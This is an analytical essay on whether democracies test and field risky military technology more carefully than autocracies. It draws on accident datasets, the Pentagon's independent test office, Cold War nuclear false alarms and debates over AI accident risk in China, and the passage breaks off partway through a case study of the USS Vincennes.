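# Does Regime Type Predict How Carefully States Test and Field Risky Military Technology?

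## What it would mean for one kind of government to be more careful

Governments build and test technologies that can kill many people by accident, including nuclear weapons, nerve agents, cultured pathogens, new aircraft and rockets. Scholars disagree about whether being democratic or autocratic affects how carefully a government does this, how often things go wrong and how openly it admits them. Some hold that democracies take more care, others that secrecy, organisations and rivalry matter more, and others point to autocracies that have been careful. The question has become pressing because the United States and China are competing over artificial intelligence, and many people expect a disaster to come from the Chinese side. Drexel and Kelley warned in Foreign Affairs (2023) that Beijing's hurry to advance had invited disaster before. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has doubts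 about the expectation that China will cause the disaster, explained the reasoning behind it in an interview with AI2050, a fellowship programme for AI researchers. On this reasoning, running hazardous industries safely takes strong democratic institutions, a free press and civic groups that can expose hidden violations, and China lacks them. An accident could also do harm well beyond the place where it happens. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software contributes to military accidents, names an accident at sea as one of the likelier triggers of a conflict between the two countries, and recalls that computerised early warning systems produced several near-miss nuclear crises during the Cold War.

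### Three kinds of government

Regime type means how a state's rulers gain power and can lose it. In a democracy, voters can remove the leaders in competitive elections and a free press can criticise them. A party autocracy has no such elections, but the ruling party constrains its leaders to some degree, as in China for most of the period since Mao. In a personalist autocracy, one person holds power with few institutional limits, as Saddam Hussein did in Iraq.

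Party autocracies should be separated from personalist ones because their leaders face different dangers. In 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev after making sure that the secret police would go along, and nearly all of them kept their posts. They could remove a leader who had blundered without ruining themselves. Stalin's colleagues could not, because he controlled both the police and appointments. This difference helps test two explanations of why leaders take care. If they take care because somebody can punish them for failure, party autocracies should look more like democracies than like personalist autocracies. If they take care because the press uncovers hidden accidents, both kinds of autocracy should do badly.

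The label applies to a state in a given period, so the Soviet Union gets a different label in 1950 than in 1970. Juntas and ruling families are hard to classify because they sometimes share power much as a party does and sometimes serve one man. China has become harder to classify since 2018, when its legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms.

### Care from the drawing board to the repair

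Care is the effort a state makes, before and after fielding a technology, to find and reduce the harm it can do by accident. The definition concerns effort because results depend partly on luck, and a careless programme can go years without a disaster. It leaves out harm that the state intends, so a government can handle a weapon with great care and still use it to commit atrocities. The Small Arms Survey, a research centre in Geneva, tracks explosions at ammunition depots, and its *Definition and classification of UEMS* adopts a United Nations wording in which an accident is "an undesired event, which results in harm".

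A large military drone can illustrate what care involves at each stage of a weapon's life, starting with design. The designers decide what the aircraft will do if it loses its radio link to the ground, how much strain the tail can bear and whether one broken part can bring it down. Care here means asking how the aircraft could fail and accepting the extra weight, expense or delay of a backup. Design may matter most in software-heavy systems, whose operators have to work with any mistakes the designers made. *Machine Failing* looks for the causes of accidents in how armed forces buy systems and write software. Its examples include the navigation software of the *John S. McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with a tanker in 2017.

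Developmental testing comes next. Engineers check whether the drone meets its specification, usually on a test range with expert crews. A careful programme pushes the aircraft past its expected limits and lets a failed test delay the schedule. Operational testing means trying the weapon under realistic conditions with ordinary users before the state buys or issues it in quantity. It catches problems that experts work around without noticing, such as a confusing display or an engine that fails in dust. The people who want the weapon are badly placed to run this test, so in 1983 the US Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon test office) to judge weapons independently of the services that buy them.

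Fielding means giving the system to military units for real use. Care at this point might mean starting with small numbers, limiting where crews may fly, training them properly and supplying enough spare parts. Shortening tests can be reasonable in wartime, when soldiers may die for lack of a weapon that is still being tested, but it would be careless to do so without considering the risks.

Once a technology is fielded, care depends on incident reporting. Units report to their superiors, who need the information to prevent the next crash, and governments report to the public. A state can have good internal reporting and tell the public almost nothing. Ding told AI2050 that fear of punishment had discouraged people in Chinese civil aviation from reporting errors, and that the authorities responded with heavier penalties for failing to report. American aviation instead protects people who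 report errors. He described reporting in the two systems as equally rigorous, though he based this on initial interviews. He also found that international associations of nuclear and aviation companies collect safety data in confidence, because operators of a badly run plant will share figures with their peers that they would never publish.

The last stage is correction, which means grounding the fleet, redesigning the part, retraining the crews, and then checking that the repair worked. A government can easily announce these steps and then skimp on them.

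Governments of every kind keep many test plans and results secret, so researchers tend to fall back on evidence from accidents, which are the hardest to hide.

### Why accident counts mislead

Drone Wars' *Accidents Will Happen* (2019), a dataset from a British research group, lists 254 crashes of large military drones between 2009 and 2018. American forces operated 178 of the drones, and British forces, the next highest, operated 14. These counts don't measure how careful each country was, because American forces flew far more of these drones than anyone else.

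Analysts usually adjust accident counts for exposure by dividing them by flight hours, reactor years or the number of tests. This helps a good deal, but many states keep their flight hours secret, and the choice of denominator can bias the comparison. In the Drone Wars data, 28 percent of crashes happened during take-off or landing, which take up only a few minutes of a long flight. An air force that flies many short sorties will therefore tend to have a worse hourly accident rate than one that flies a few long patrols, even if its crews are just as careful.

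The age of a technology is another confounding factor, because it varies with regime type and could produce a difference on its own. New designs fail more often than mature ones, so comparing one country's first jet fighter with another's third reveals little about the effect of politics. Wealth is another, because rich states can afford simulators, spare parts and early retirement for worn-out aircraft, and most long-established democracies are rich. The standard examples don't separate wealth from regime type. Ding mentions Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, in India, as the precedents people have in mind when they worry about China. India was a democracy in 1984, so if Bhopal is evidence of anything general, it is evidence about poverty and weak regulation.

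War also makes the crash numbers harder to interpret. Drone Wars attributed between five and nine of the 254 crashes it counted to enemy fire. Its 2024 update, *MALE performance anxiety*, added 25 crashes of medium-altitude, long-endurance drones and noted a rise in shoot-downs. A government may prefer to report a malfunction as a combat loss, or the reverse, depending on which embarrasses it less.

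The reporting share, the fraction of accidents that a state makes known, distorts comparisons between regimes more than any other factor. Drone Wars built its list from official accident investigations, freedom of information requests and press reports, all of which are easier to get in an open society. A country with no information law and no independent newspapers will be missing entries for reasons unrelated to how safely it flies its drones.

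An invented example shows how much underreporting can distort a comparison. State X has 3 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours and reports all of them. State Y has 6 and reports 40 percent. X's published rate is 3.0 and Y's is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4, so Y looks a fifth safer although its true rate is twice as high.

An outsider sees only the 3.0 and the 2.4. The published rate is the true rate multiplied by the reporting share, so:

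true rate = published rate ÷ reporting share

Y's true rate is 2.4 divided by the share of its serious accidents that it reports, which the outsider does not know. If X reports all of its accidents, its true rate is 3.0, so Y is worse than X if it reports less than 80 percent of its own (2.4 ÷ 3.0) and safer if it reports more. The published rates do not show which is the case. If X reports only 75 percent of its accidents, its true rate is 4, and Y is worse only if it reports less than 60 percent.

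By the same arithmetic, reform can make a state look less safe. If Y cuts its true accident rate from 6 to 4.5 while raising the share of accidents it reports from 40 to 80 percent, its published rate rises from 2.4 to 3.6. A newspaper would then report that Y's air force had become more dangerous.

Democracies do not report everything. Drone Wars found that American crashes seemed to fall in the last three years of its data, while the Pentagon's mishap statistics stayed roughly level. The group's explanation is that the armed forces had become less willing to acknowledge crashes when they happened. If that is right, the share of crashes reported immediately fell within a single democracy in a few years, with no change of regime. In Britain, according to Drone Wars' *Watchkeeper drones scrapped*, the Ministry of Defence released information about the crash of an armed Reaper drone in December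 2021 only after the group had appealed against a refusal and contacted the Information Commissioner, who enforces the freedom of information law.

Some accidents become public only after a delay. The disclosure lag is the time between an accident and the responsible government's public acknowledgement of it. The newest American investigation report that Drone Wars had in 2019 was published that February and covered a crash in August 2017. The lag in that case was at most eighteen months, since officials may have confirmed the crash earlier. Lags distort recent figures most. The group's 2024 update included three American crashes from 2023 that had only just come to light, so any count for 2023 made at the end of that year was too low.

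### Evidence that a government cannot easily withhold

Some evidence does not depend on what a government chooses to publish. Accidents can leave physical traces, such as radioactive fallout, contaminated soil or characteristic damage in victims' bodies. Foreign instruments can detect an event from a distance, as Swedish monitors detected Chernobyl's fallout in April 1986 before Moscow had announced anything. A change of regime or a declassification law sometimes opens archives, and historians can then compare what officials knew with what they said. Occasionally several governments test the same weapon, so the main difference between the tests is who ran them.

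None of these kinds of evidence is free of bias. Traces and foreign sensors favour big events in the open air and will miss a fire in a hangar. They also show that something went wrong but reveal little about the precautions taken beforehand. Archives have the best information on care itself because they hold the warnings and test reports, but they open unevenly. Historians know more about Soviet programmes than about Chinese ones, and it would be easy to mistake that for a difference in safety. When two states test the same weapon, they may do so in different climates, with different crews and for different purposes, and a buyer may rely on the seller's data. Still, if several of these kinds of evidence point the same way, they are worth much more than a ranking of published rates.

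### The missing dataset

The obvious way to settle the question would be to use a dataset of military accidents across many countries and years that also recorded exposure and regime type. No such dataset appears to be public, and the nearest attempts suffer from the problems above. David Learmount compiled *Flight International*'s list of military aircraft accidents for 1994 from a database covering some 140 air forces and paramilitary arms. He cautioned readers against using the list for statistical calculations or comparisons, because some countries released nothing and others released a great deal.

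Accidental explosions at ammunition depots are the best candidate for a test. *Linking the Unplanned Explosions at Munitions Sites Database to the Global Framework* (Fabre and Watson, 2025) describes the Small Arms Survey's record of 674 such explosions in 108 countries between 1979 and 2024, with more than 31,000 casualties. Depot explosions are hard to hide, so the share reported should be fairly high even in closed countries. The database includes the deadliest of the past five years, which killed or injured more than 700 people in 2021 in Bata, Equatorial Guinea, a personalist autocracy. But the largest group of explosions, 28.9 percent, has no determined or recorded cause, including cases where the depot's owners know the cause and have not shared it. Rich democracies have unexplained explosions too. Mailhot's *Investigating The Links* noted that the cause of a 2022 explosion at a munitions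 store in Berlin's Grunewald forest remained unclear.

Mailhot's essay compared the explosions with government effectiveness, which differs from regime type because an autocracy can have a more capable civil service than a democracy. A researcher could easily add regime type, because the Small Arms Survey's *Unplanned Explosions at Munitions Sites (UEMS)* page offers the full data on request. But the researcher would lack data on exposure, meaning the tonnage and age of each state's stockpile. The result would also be evidence about how well states maintain aging weapons, and hardly any about how they test new ones.

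Work on civilian disasters has gone further. *Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and Policy Disasters* (2021) covers financial crises and natural and technological disasters in seventy countries over sixty years. It finds greater risk where information flows poorly and where there are more veto players, meaning people or bodies whose consent a change of policy requires. Democracies tend to have better information flow, which should lower their risk, but many also have courts, second chambers and coalition partners that can block a remedy, which should raise it. *Do sanctions spell disaster?* finds a clearer difference between regimes. Economic sanctions leave companies with less money for safety, and damage from technological accidents rises under sanctions in non-democracies but not in democracies. The paper attributes this to elected governments' stronger incentives to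 enforce the rules. Secrecy distorts this kind of result less than it distorts a ranking of states by their accident records, because if a state always hides the same fraction of its accidents, its published figures will still rise in proportion to the true ones. However, a government under sanctions may change how much it hides, which would weaken the comparison.

Research on aviation shows that linking political data to accident records is manageable. In *Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety*, Faure and Cáceres Malachowski (2025) combined Aviation Safety Network accident records for 1996 to 2022 with political indicators from the World Bank and V-Dem, a project that rates countries' institutions each year. They found that politically unstable countries had worse aviation safety. They tested stability rather than regime type, but V-Dem also rates democracy, so the same method would work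 for regime type. Military aircraft are harder to study because a researcher would need each air force's flight hours and a believable estimate of the share of accidents it reports, and the most secretive states publish neither.

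## The case that democracies take more care

The argument that democracies take more care with dangerous technology starts from the political risk that accidents pose to their leaders. Elected leaders may lose office if a new weapon kills its own crews or people living near the test range, so they have a reason to pay for tests that would catch the fault. An autocrat who controls the police and the newspapers can often stay in power after the same accident, and may prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

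### How elections could lead to safer weapons

For elections to make leaders more careful, voters must hear about deaths from weapons accidents, and those deaths must lose the leader votes. Somebody outside the weapons programme must be able to check it before an accident, and people inside it must be able to report a fault without ruining themselves. It also helps if victims can sue, because the government then faces consequences for its failures between elections too.

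Some of the best evidence that leaders lose office over deaths comes from natural disasters. In *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores and Smith (2012) compared governments by the size of the leader's coalition, the people whose support he needs to stay in power. In a democracy that is a large part of the electorate, while in a dictatorship it may be a few generals and party officials. A disaster alone did little political harm to leaders with large coalitions, but one that killed many people brought protests and shortened their time in office. Leaders with small coalitions faced more protests and shorter tenures after any disaster, and the number of deaths made little difference. A democratic leader therefore gains more by keeping the death toll down. Quiroz Flores and Smith think this explains why many more people die in disasters under small-coalition governments.

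Earthquakes are an imperfect comparison for weapons accidents. Voters can blame a government for causing a weapons accident but not an earthquake, which should make leaders more careful with weapons. But governments often hide failed weapons tests, which they can't do with an earthquake. Voters may also reward a leader more for handling a disaster well than for spending money to prevent one, in which case elections would lead to good relief work but mediocre testing.

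Autocrats also have reason to protect the people they depend on. In *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores studied where governments install sea-level stations, which help warn of ocean hazards. Governments with large coalitions invested more in them, but regimes of every kind, including single-party ones, invested heavily when the capital was near the coast. By the same reasoning, a dictator might insist on thorough tests of the aircraft that carries his generals but hardly test his conscripts' rifles.

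Reporters and opposition politicians gain by exposing failures, so voters don't have to rely on the government to admit them. Governments are therefore more likely to lose votes over deaths. This exposure probably works less well for weapons than for food or railways, because democratic governments can classify test results and few reporters get onto a test range.

Courts can make governments pay for accidents that never become an election issue. In the United States, however, they do little for soldiers, the people a badly tested weapon is most likely to hurt. The Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that soldiers cannot sue the federal government for injuries that arise from their service.

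Internal reporting may matter more than any of this, because it can prevent the accident. In a democracy, an engineer who reports a crack a week before a deadline may damage his career, but he can go to a legislator or a newspaper if his superiors ignore him. In a harsh dictatorship he may go to prison, and his superiors have the same reason to keep quiet, so the leader may hear only good news until there is an accident. The problem should be worst under a personalist ruler, whose officials have no party strong enough to protect them.

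### Why Congress created the Pentagon test office

The Pentagon test office is the clearest case of a legislature making a military test its weapons better. According to the National Academies, Congress passed a law in 1971 requiring the Defense Department to report operational test results, and the department told each service to assign the testing to commands independent of the weapon's developers. Those commands still answered to the chief of their own service.

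By 1983 many members of Congress thought this was too weak. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) reproduces Senator William Roth's statement to a hearing that June. Roth said that contractors' employees sometimes carried out the tests. They were skilled technicians, which made them poor stand-ins for ordinary soldiers, and their jobs depended on production going ahead. He added that officers and civilians in the Pentagon had staked their reputations on the same weapons, and that the director of testing did not control his own budget, which came through the under secretary responsible for buying the weapons. Roth accepted that haste had benefits, as long as somebody independent checked the results.

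Asman (1983) made a similar case in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He complained that the services often tested weapons against easy targets and lowered the standard when results were poor. A congressional staffer told him that the Pentagon was like students who set and mark their own exams. Asman worried mainly that weapons would fail in combat and waste money, which would erode public support for defence spending. Accidents were a smaller part of the case for reform, although the Pentagon's definition of a weapon's suitability for use includes safety.

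Congress created the office over strong objections from the Pentagon's leaders and the defence industry. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* attributes this to a bipartisan coalition of members who believed the services were not telling them the truth about new weapons. A legislature controlled by a ruling party would be very unlikely to do the same.

In *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), studied 13 weapons to see whether the office made a difference. They found that it had pressed for more thorough or more realistic tests than the services had proposed. The Air Force saw no need to test a mass parachute drop from the C-17, a transport aircraft, before full production. The office insisted, and the test showed that turbulence behind aircraft flying in close formation could make parachutes collapse. The office also required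 soldiers to carry the Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile, a realistic distance before firing it. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed part, which the Army replaced.

These are strong examples because they record what the services would have done otherwise. But GAO found that the office could not guarantee that weapons were safe once units had them, or that only weapons that had passed their tests would go into full production. Programme officials often considered the extra tests a waste of time and money.

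The office only partly supports the case for democracy. The United States was already a democracy when its military services judged their own weapons tests, so elections and a free press were not enough to prevent this, though they did make it possible to correct. The correction can also be reversed. The Pentagon asked Congress unsuccessfully in 1994 to reduce the office's authority, and it cut the office's staff heavily in 2025.

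### Drexel and Kelley's warning about China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, applied this argument to AI in their 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They wrote that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China" and gave three reasons.

They argued that censorship makes Chinese society forget its disasters. In the United States, an accident can dominate the news and push legislators to act. Ohio's legislature, for example, took up new safety rules after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine in 2023. Chinese officials tend to restrict coverage, punish scapegoats and promise reforms that achieve little. After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, officials buried wreckage from the crash. People who rarely hear about accidents have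 little reason to demand safety or to distrust new technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

Drexel and Kelley also argued that a country trying to catch up takes bigger risks than the leader does. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. During its rush into the commercial satellite business in the 1990s, a rocket crashed into a Chinese town and killed an unknown number of people.

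Their other reason was that officials hide bad news to protect their careers. In the 1990s, local officials in China suppressed evidence that the blood trade was spreading HIV, and many were later promoted. The government concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and it took weeks to acknowledge that COVID-19 was spreading between people.

The claim about catching up does not depend on regime type. A democracy that has fallen behind may gamble too, and the United States was behind in space after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The other two reasons do depend on regime type and fit the accountability argument well. When people stay silent about risks, leaders get no warning before an accident, and silence afterward removes the pressure to prevent the next one.

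The choice of examples is a more serious weakness. Drexel and Kelley picked cases that had gone wrong, almost all of them civil. China's nuclear tests are the only Chinese weapons programme among them. A list of failures can show how things go wrong in an autocracy but not how often, because it omits Chinese programmes that ran safely, such as the airlines in recent decades, and unsafe programmes in democracies. Two of the largest items, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and the one-child policy, resulted from government policy rather than accidents with a new technology. Mao also ruled more like a personalist autocrat than most of his successors, so the famine is weak evidence about the party autocracy that followed him.

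Drexel and Kelley conceded that disasters could happen anywhere, that the United States also ran a high risk because it led the field, and that China's AI drive had not yet caused a crisis. They were less impressed by Beijing's AI regulations, which they thought served mainly to keep companies obedient and competitive.

Drexel has since repeated the warning. *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2024), which he wrote with Caleb Withers, describes an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes would originate in China. In *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), he called China's poor safety culture probably the greatest source of such risk, despite the government's regulations, and concluded that the United States might do more good by outcompeting China than by seeking limited safety agreements with it. But the Carnegie Endowment reported the same year that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic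 risks from advanced AI, and that in February 2025 it had launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. These steps are weak evidence of care, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that Chinese society sees no danger.

Critics worry about how Americans use the argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race with China has become an excuse for abandoning established limits on acceptable risk, and cites Drexel and Kelley's essay as an example. The United States developed those limits despite being in a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. The criticism is a little unfair to the essay, which urged American companies and the government to do more on safety. But the belief that democracies are naturally careful could still lead a democracy to take fewer precautions.

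A comparison across many countries would avoid the problem of picking failures. Elena McLean and Taehee Whang attempted one in *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020). Jeffrey Ding and other scholars cite it for the general expectation that autocracies have more technological accidents, but its finding is only that non-democracies suffer extra damage under sanctions. Weapons are also a harder test of a government's willingness to enforce safety rules, because it has to enforce them against itself, often in secret.

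### Do democracies lose fewer soldiers?

If elected leaders fear a political backlash when soldiers die, they should lose fewer soldiers in battle and test equipment properly. Valentino, Huth and Croco (*Bear Any Burden?*, 2010) found that highly democratic states suffered significantly fewer deaths in interstate wars between 1900 and 2005, and argued that accountability to citizens was the reason.

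Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011), in *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, found that volunteer armies lost far fewer soldiers than conscript armies, and that volunteer democratic armies lost especially few. They collected 309 cases of a country fighting in an interstate war, or on one front of a large war, from 1816 to 2001. For each case they recorded the number of soldiers killed, whether the army used conscripts, and how democratic the country was, on a scale from most autocratic to most democratic. The table gives the average number killed, before any adjustment for the kind of war, with the number of cases in brackets.

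| Army | Country started the war | Country came under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, democracy | 1,290 (19) | 476 (4) |
| Volunteer, autocracy | 2,821 (9) | 1,259 (5) |
| Conscript, democracy | 15,014 (23) | 114,043 (26) |
| Conscript, autocracy | 99,545 (43) | 378,815 (38) |

In every pairing the democracy lost fewer soldiers, but the gap between volunteers and conscripts was much larger than the gap between regimes. When Horowitz and colleagues controlled for factors such as the war's length and each side's strategy, regime type had no significant effect on its own. Among volunteer armies that started wars, democracies and autocracies became statistically indistinguishable. Among conscript armies that were attacked, democracies did worse, with 156,000 predicted deaths against 37,000 for autocracies, excluding the bloodiest cases. The democracy's survival was often at stake in these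 wars. The estimates are rough, and some categories contain only a handful of armies.

Horowitz and colleagues prefer an explanation based on cost. A state has to pay volunteers enough to make them enlist and spend money training them, so it has a reason not to waste them, whereas conscripts are cheap. In an earlier study, Vasquez (2005) relied more directly on accountability, arguing that conscription puts the sons of influential families at risk and so makes democratic leaders cautious. He found that democratic conscript armies lost fewer soldiers than democratic volunteer armies, but his data included hundreds of minor disputes with few or no deaths. Horowitz and colleagues found the opposite in full-scale wars.

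If cost is the deciding factor, an autocracy with an expensive professional air force also has good reason to test its aircraft. Battle deaths are only indirect evidence, because they depend on the enemy and on strategy as well as on how well the equipment works.

### People who cannot vote

The main objection to the case for democratic care is that democratic leaders answer to voters, and many of the people a weapon endangers are not voters. They may be foreigners living under a flight path, or the subjects of a colony used as a test range. The history of war gives this objection some support. In *Restraint or Propellant?*, Downes (2007) studied how many civilians states killed in interstate wars between 1900 and 2003. He found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. In wars of attrition, where each side tries to wear the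 other down, democracies killed about as many as autocracies did and perhaps more. Democracies did not appear to have improved in recent wars.

Downes took this as some support for the idea that accountability shapes how democracies fight. A leader who will lose office if he loses the war, or too many of his own soldiers, has a reason to bomb the enemy's cities. The accountability that protects a democracy's own people may therefore put others in more danger.

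Defenders of the democratic case can reply that bombing a city is deliberate, unlike an accident. They are right that Downes's results are not direct evidence about testing, since a government can deliberately kill civilians with a thoroughly tested weapon. But the results do bear on why democratic leaders would take care. If they were motivated by a general respect for human life, it should have restrained them in war as well. If they are motivated by fear of the voters, they will protect outsiders only when voters care about them.

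Autocrats may be no better towards outsiders. In an ISSF roundtable, a set of reviews by security scholars, one contributor responded to Jonathan Caverley's argument that voters will support an aggressive foreign policy if somebody else bears the burden. Autocrats may have this problem even more, the contributor replied, since they can tax the poor or force them into the army. If both arguments are right, the worst accidents in democratic weapons programmes should tend to hurt people without a vote, while those in autocratic programmes could hurt almost anyone outside the ruling circle.

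## The case that secrecy, organisations and rivalry matter more

Voters can punish a government for careless weapons testing only if they find out about it, and democracies keep much of their weapons work secret. Some scholars therefore look for the causes of accidents in conditions that democracies and autocracies share. On this view, voters do not control a secret weapons programme even in a democracy, because a few officials decide how much danger to accept and outsiders cannot object. Its officers work in a hierarchy much like an autocracy's, with deadlines to meet and careers to protect, and they fear that a rival will get the weapon first. Most of the evidence comes from studies written to explain accidents with American weapons, not to compare regimes.

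President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could act even if they lost contact with him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) notes that he knew this raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command" starting a nuclear war. He kept the decision secret, so neither American voters nor the Europeans who lived near the weapons could hold him to account.

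### Two theories of why accidents happen

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accidents theory in 1984, after studying the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. He argued that a system is prone to accidents if it combines interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that the system's parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that a fault can spread quickly, leaving little time to stop it. A nuclear reactor has both properties. An assembly line is tightly coupled but not complex, because a worker can see what has jammed, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely causes another to fail.

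When a system's faults spread quickly, someone at the top needs the authority to act at once, but when those faults are also hard to understand, the people nearest the machine need the freedom to work out what is wrong. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both demands, so serious accidents would happen sooner or later in such systems, however good the staff were.

High reliability theorists, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied organisations such as the US Navy's aircraft carriers, which land jets on a moving deck and have few accidents. In their account, these organisations put safety first, have backup people and equipment, train constantly and study their failures. Authority also shifts under pressure, so that a senior officer will defer to a junior sailor who knows more about the problem.

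Perrow's argument implies that a democracy cannot avoid accidents through better politics, only by simplifying the technology or doing without it. La Porte and Roberts's work implies that care depends on habits a navy could learn under any government, although junior sailors may find it harder to speak up in a state where contradicting a superior is dangerous.

The theories are difficult to test against each other, because a plane crash seems to support Perrow and a falling crash rate seems to support his critics. The high reliability findings may also apply less well to new weapons than to mature ones, because a prototype's crew has nothing like the thousands of practice landings that a carrier crew can learn from. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

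### Sagan's search through the American nuclear record

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but its safety record is weaker than that suggests. The political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long list of close calls.

On 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, mistakenly warned that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The station had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators took the combination for an attack. The tape and the satellite were each harmless, but together they caused a false alarm, which is what Perrow meant by interactive complexity.

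In another case during the same crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana got around a safeguard as they hurried to get the first Minuteman missiles ready. A launch was supposed to need the consent of two separate control centres, but only one was finished, so the officers rigged the equipment to let that one launch the missiles alone. They were trying to strengthen the country's defences in an emergency, but they removed a protection against an unauthorised launch.

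Sagan concluded that normal accidents theory explained the record better than high reliability theory, which depends on organisations studying their mistakes. He also found that the Air Force had kept crashes of B-52 bombers carrying hydrogen bombs out of official histories, which made it harder for later officers to learn from them.

He was sceptical of backups too, because each added check makes a system more complicated and can make its operators overconfident. In *On the Brink*, a review in The American Scholar of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, he gave the example of an American bomber that flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007 with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wings. The pilots thought the missiles were conventional, and nobody had checked because everyone assumed someone else would.

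A high reliability theorist could reply that people or equipment stopped each of these incidents short of disaster, though Sagan's evidence is not enough to tell whether that was skill or luck. It does show that an established democracy, with a free press and regular elections, could run its most dangerous weapons carelessly for years without the public knowing. But he studied only American weapons, so he could not show that an autocracy would have done no worse.

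### False warnings on both sides

Cold War missile warning systems allow a rough comparison, because both superpowers built them for the same purpose and both had false alarms.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president on board. Software that simulated a Soviet attack had passed from a test into the live display. Citing Pentagon briefings, the press reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. Nobody could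 explain how the simulation had reached the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

The next serious alarm began at 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more, and bomber crews started their engines. Satellites and radars showed nothing, and different command posts saw different numbers of missiles, so officers concluded within minutes that the warning was false. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), explained the cause in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format it would use for a real attack, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip changed some of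 the zeros to twos, and NORAD's staff had no display showing what they were sending. The fault recurred on 6 June while the staff were trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again.

The random failure of a 46-cent chip fits the idea of a normal accident, but NORAD could have foreseen the danger of filling a routine test message with the wording of an attack warning. The 1979 alarm was also at least partly foreseeable, because a simulated attack had already caused a false warning in 1962. GAO (1985) told a congressional committee that lax test procedures had contributed to these alarms and that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

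Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its weapons, because trained people had recognised the errors before anyone took an irreversible step. Sagan objected that the same error might have looked more convincing during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. An overlap with a test was plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the June alarms, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in training, and one seemed threatening enough for American commanders to hold an emergency conference.

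The best-known Soviet false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Tension was high at the time, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a warning bunker south of Moscow when the computers reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames. Petrov judged the warning false, mainly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today. He also distrusted the satellite system, and ground-based radar showed nothing unusual.

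The American and Soviet warning systems failed in broadly similar ways, and in both countries the duty officers noticed that the data did not fit a real attack and conflicted with other sensors' readings. This supports the view that the technology and the organisation mattered more than the regime. However, nobody can compare how often the two systems failed, because the Soviet records are mostly closed and the American ones are poor. NORAD kept no count of false messages caused by its equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year.

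### How armed forces buy software

Jeffrey Ding thinks both theories start too late. In *Machine Failing* he argues that scholars concentrate on how armed forces operate a weapon after fielding it, although its designers have often settled the main safety questions years earlier. He calls his alternative "software development lifecycle theory". American armed forces have usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its users try it only near the end. Ding says this method causes accidents because the controls may be confusing, the designers may never learn how crews will really use the system, and faults found in testing may be too expensive to fix.

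His first full case is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out from successive readings during combat. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in Vietnam on ships with similar equipment, had argued fiercely for an indicator of climb or descent. He recalled that the Navy would review a long requirements document and then come to a single meeting of a few hours.

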